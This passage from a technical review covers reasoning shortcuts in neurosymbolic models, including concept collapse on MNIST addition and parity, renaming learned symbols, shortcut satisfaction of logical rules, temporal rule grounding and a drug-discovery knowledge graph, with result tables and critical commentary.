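Bortolotti and colleagues trained six models on addition and parity without concept annotations. All six processed each digit separately. They gave DeepProbLog the rule. The concept bottleneck model used a layer with weights for pairs of digits, because a linear layer can't express these rules. Deep Symbolic Learning filled in a truth table using fuzzy logic, and a variant of DeepProbLog did so using probabilistic logic. The BEARS variant combined one learned table with several extractors. The self-explaining network computed new weights for each input and also had to reconstruct the images.

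The table shows mean F1 scores and collapse in percent. To compute the rule score, the researchers matched the learned layer's symbols to the true digits, then fed those digits to the layer.

| Model | Addition: labels | Addition: concepts | Addition: rule | Parity: labels | Parity: concepts | Parity: rule | Parity: collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, rule given | 98 | 99 | – | 99 | 43 | – | 36 |
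| Concept bottleneck | 98 | 99 | 100 | 90 | 9 | 54 | 66 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 96 | 98 | 100 | 94 | 7 | 52 | 80 |
| DeepProbLog, rule learned | 91 | 92 | 90 | 99 | 7 | 50 | 80 |
| BEARS, rule learned | 76 | 87 | 67 | 99 | 30 | 36 | 22 |
| Self-explaining network | 97 | 80 | 75 | 99 | 49 | 53 | 1 |

On addition, the concept bottleneck model recovered both the digits and the rule, as the theorem predicts. On parity, every model learned the labels, but no learned rule was much better than guessing between odd and even.

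A test with computer-generated objects gave the same result. The concept bottleneck model scored 99% on the labels, 19% on the concepts and 1% on the rule. On BDD-OIA, it scored 62% on the actions, 43% on the concepts and 42% on the rules. Its collapse was only 6%, compared with 88% for DeepProbLog, although their concept scores were nearly equal. The collapse may be low simply because the model was far from optimal.

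The concept bottleneck model needed two kinds of supervision to score well on digit pairs missing from its training data. On the parity task, when training left out pairs of an even digit followed by an odd one, the model scored 99% on familiar pairs and 1% on the missing ones. Training the layer that learns the rule on true digits and their labels left the score on missing pairs at 1%. Annotating all the digits raised it to 40%, and doing both raised it to 97%. Even then, the learned rule scored only 69% when given the true digits of the missing pairs.

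On the parity task, none of reconstruction, entropy maximization and contrastive learning made the concepts or the rule more accurate, though contrastive learning reduced collapse.

### Renaming concepts after training

Since the learned concepts have no names, the model could choose its own symbols and researchers could name them afterwards. The usual method applies the Hungarian algorithm to some annotated examples to find the one-to-one match between symbols and true concepts that has the highest overall correlation.

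This works if the model has only permuted the digits. In one run on addition, the concept bottleneck model's table gave 8 as the sum of symbol 0 and itself, because symbol 0 stood for a 4. It gave 0 as the sum of symbol 7 and itself, because symbol 7 stood for a 0. Renaming the symbols produced the ordinary addition table. Topan and colleagues used the same idea to repair SATNet, but they found the names from the solved grids.

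Renaming fails if the model has merged digits. An extractor that outputs one symbol for all even digits and another for all odd ones can't distinguish a 4 from a 6. The best renaming matches one symbol to a single even digit and the other to a single odd digit, so about 20% of the readings are correct. If all digits are equally common, the mean F1 score is 6.7% and the collapse is 80%. After renaming, Deep Symbolic Learning and the DeepProbLog variant both had an F1 score of 7% and a collapse of 80% on parity, so they had probably merged the digits this way.

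The two symbols could correctly be named "even" and "odd", but nobody could use them to add or multiply digits. Renaming also fails if a symbol depends on several concepts at once, for example if the reading of the left digit changes with the right one. The annotated examples can therefore also be used to check whether renaming is enough, which it isn't if accuracy is still low after the best match.

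### Satisfying a rule without learning from it

A network can also satisfy a given rule without learning anything useful from it, which Li and colleagues call shortcut satisfaction in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (2023). The rule "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, so a network can satisfy it by never predicting P, without learning anything about Q. To prevent this, they add variables to the logical connectives to encode how the network satisfies a rule, and train these variables along with the network.

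In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) tested this with a task inspired by Li and colleagues' work. A network learns MNIST digits from labelled images of every digit except 6. For 6, it gets unlabelled images and a rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. The network can satisfy this rule by never classifying an upside-down image as a 9.

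Their own method writes the rules as matrices in which each row represents a rule and each column a statement or its negation. If two conditions are true to degrees 0.9 and 0.8, the method subtracts their shortfalls, 0.1 and 0.2, from 1, so both together are true to degree 0.7. For prohibitions, it adds a helper statement that becomes true when the network breaks the rule, and training pushes this statement towards false. Every network output corresponds to one logical statement, so a violation produces a gradient for the responsible output.

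The comparison included NeurASP, which connects a neural network to an answer set solver, and DeepStochLog, which uses probabilistic grammars. The percentages in the table are for MNIST and are averaged over ten runs.

| Method | All digits correct | Upside-down 6 not read as 9 | 6 recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, no rule | 88.4 | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepProbLog | 87.2 | 93.7 | 0.0 |
| Semantic Loss | 76.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
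| Logic Tensor Networks | 60.5 | 99.6 | 7.8 |
| NeurASP | 87.6 | 98.8 | 0.0 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 83.5 | 96.9 | 0.0 |
| DeepStochLog | 97.0 | 35.0 | 97.7 |
| Matrix method | 96.7 | 77.7 | 92.3 |

The plain network read two thirds of the upside-down 6s as 9s, as their shape suggests. Most of the methods that used the rule unlearned this and never learned the 6. DeepStochLog kept reading most upside-down 6s as 9s and recognized nearly all the 6s. It also beat the matrix method when 9 was the missing digit, by 96.2% to 65.6%, so the results don't support the claim that the matrix method balances the two aims best. The failure of Li and colleagues' method is surprising because they designed it to prevent such failures. Takemura and Inoue trained every model for only five passes through 10,000 examples, which may have put some methods at a disadvantage.

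They also used MNIST-Half, starting with its four sums and adding up to three more. With the four sums, NeurASP and the matrix method both got 41.1% of the digits right, the same as either of the task's two shortcuts would get on these test images. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 raised the matrix method to 68.3% and NeurASP to 97.4%. With all seven sums, both exceeded 99%. DeepProbLog stayed at 0.2% throughout. Logic Tensor Networks stayed at 19.1%, about the score for giving every image the same answer.

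Takemura and Inoue attribute the difference to how directly each method ties network outputs to logical statements. But the sum 0 + 2 = 2 already removes both shortcuts, because it fixes the 2, which fixes the 3 and the 4. Methods that still failed after that had a training problem rather than a shortcut. DeepProbLog's result is also hard to reconcile with the 43% it reached on the same four sums in the BEARS experiments. The rules as printed also specify the intended digits for each sum, so a label of 5 requires the readings 2 and 3. Taken literally, they would exclude both shortcuts from the start.

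Takemura and Inoue themselves note that a direct connection isn't enough, since NeurASP has one and still failed to learn the 6.

### Temporal rules and drug discovery

Rules can also describe the order of events. In *Grounding LTLf Specifications in Image Sequences*, Umili, Capobianco and De Giacomo (2023) trained an image classifier on image sequences labeled only by whether each sequence follows a given temporal rule. They translated the rule into a finite automaton, a machine that changes state with each symbol it receives, and used fuzzy logic to make the automaton differentiable.

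Shortcuts arise here when two symbols have the same effect in every state. For example, if the rule is that no car may pass after a red light has appeared, red lights and cars can change the automaton's state, but pedestrians and empty roads never do. An extractor can therefore swap or merge pedestrians and empty roads in sequences of any length without changing a label. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco extended the approach to reinforcement learning in *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) and added an algorithm that checks which symbols a temporal rule can ground, about a thousand times more efficiently than earlier techniques.

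DeLong, Gadiya and colleagues (2024) found a related failure in drug discovery. Their system, MARS, predicts which biological process a drug affects and uses weighted logical rules to explain how the drug acts. It works on a knowledge graph, a network of facts that connects drugs, proteins and biological processes. MARS and similar systems often predicted the right process by favouring nodes with many connections rather than by following the biological rules. "Reasoning shortcut" has a looser meaning here because no extractor misclassifies an input, but the correct answer still comes with a wrong explanation. After DeLong and colleagues corrected for the bias towards highly connected nodes, MARS performed about as well as the best existing models, and its explanations agreed with known drug mechanisms.
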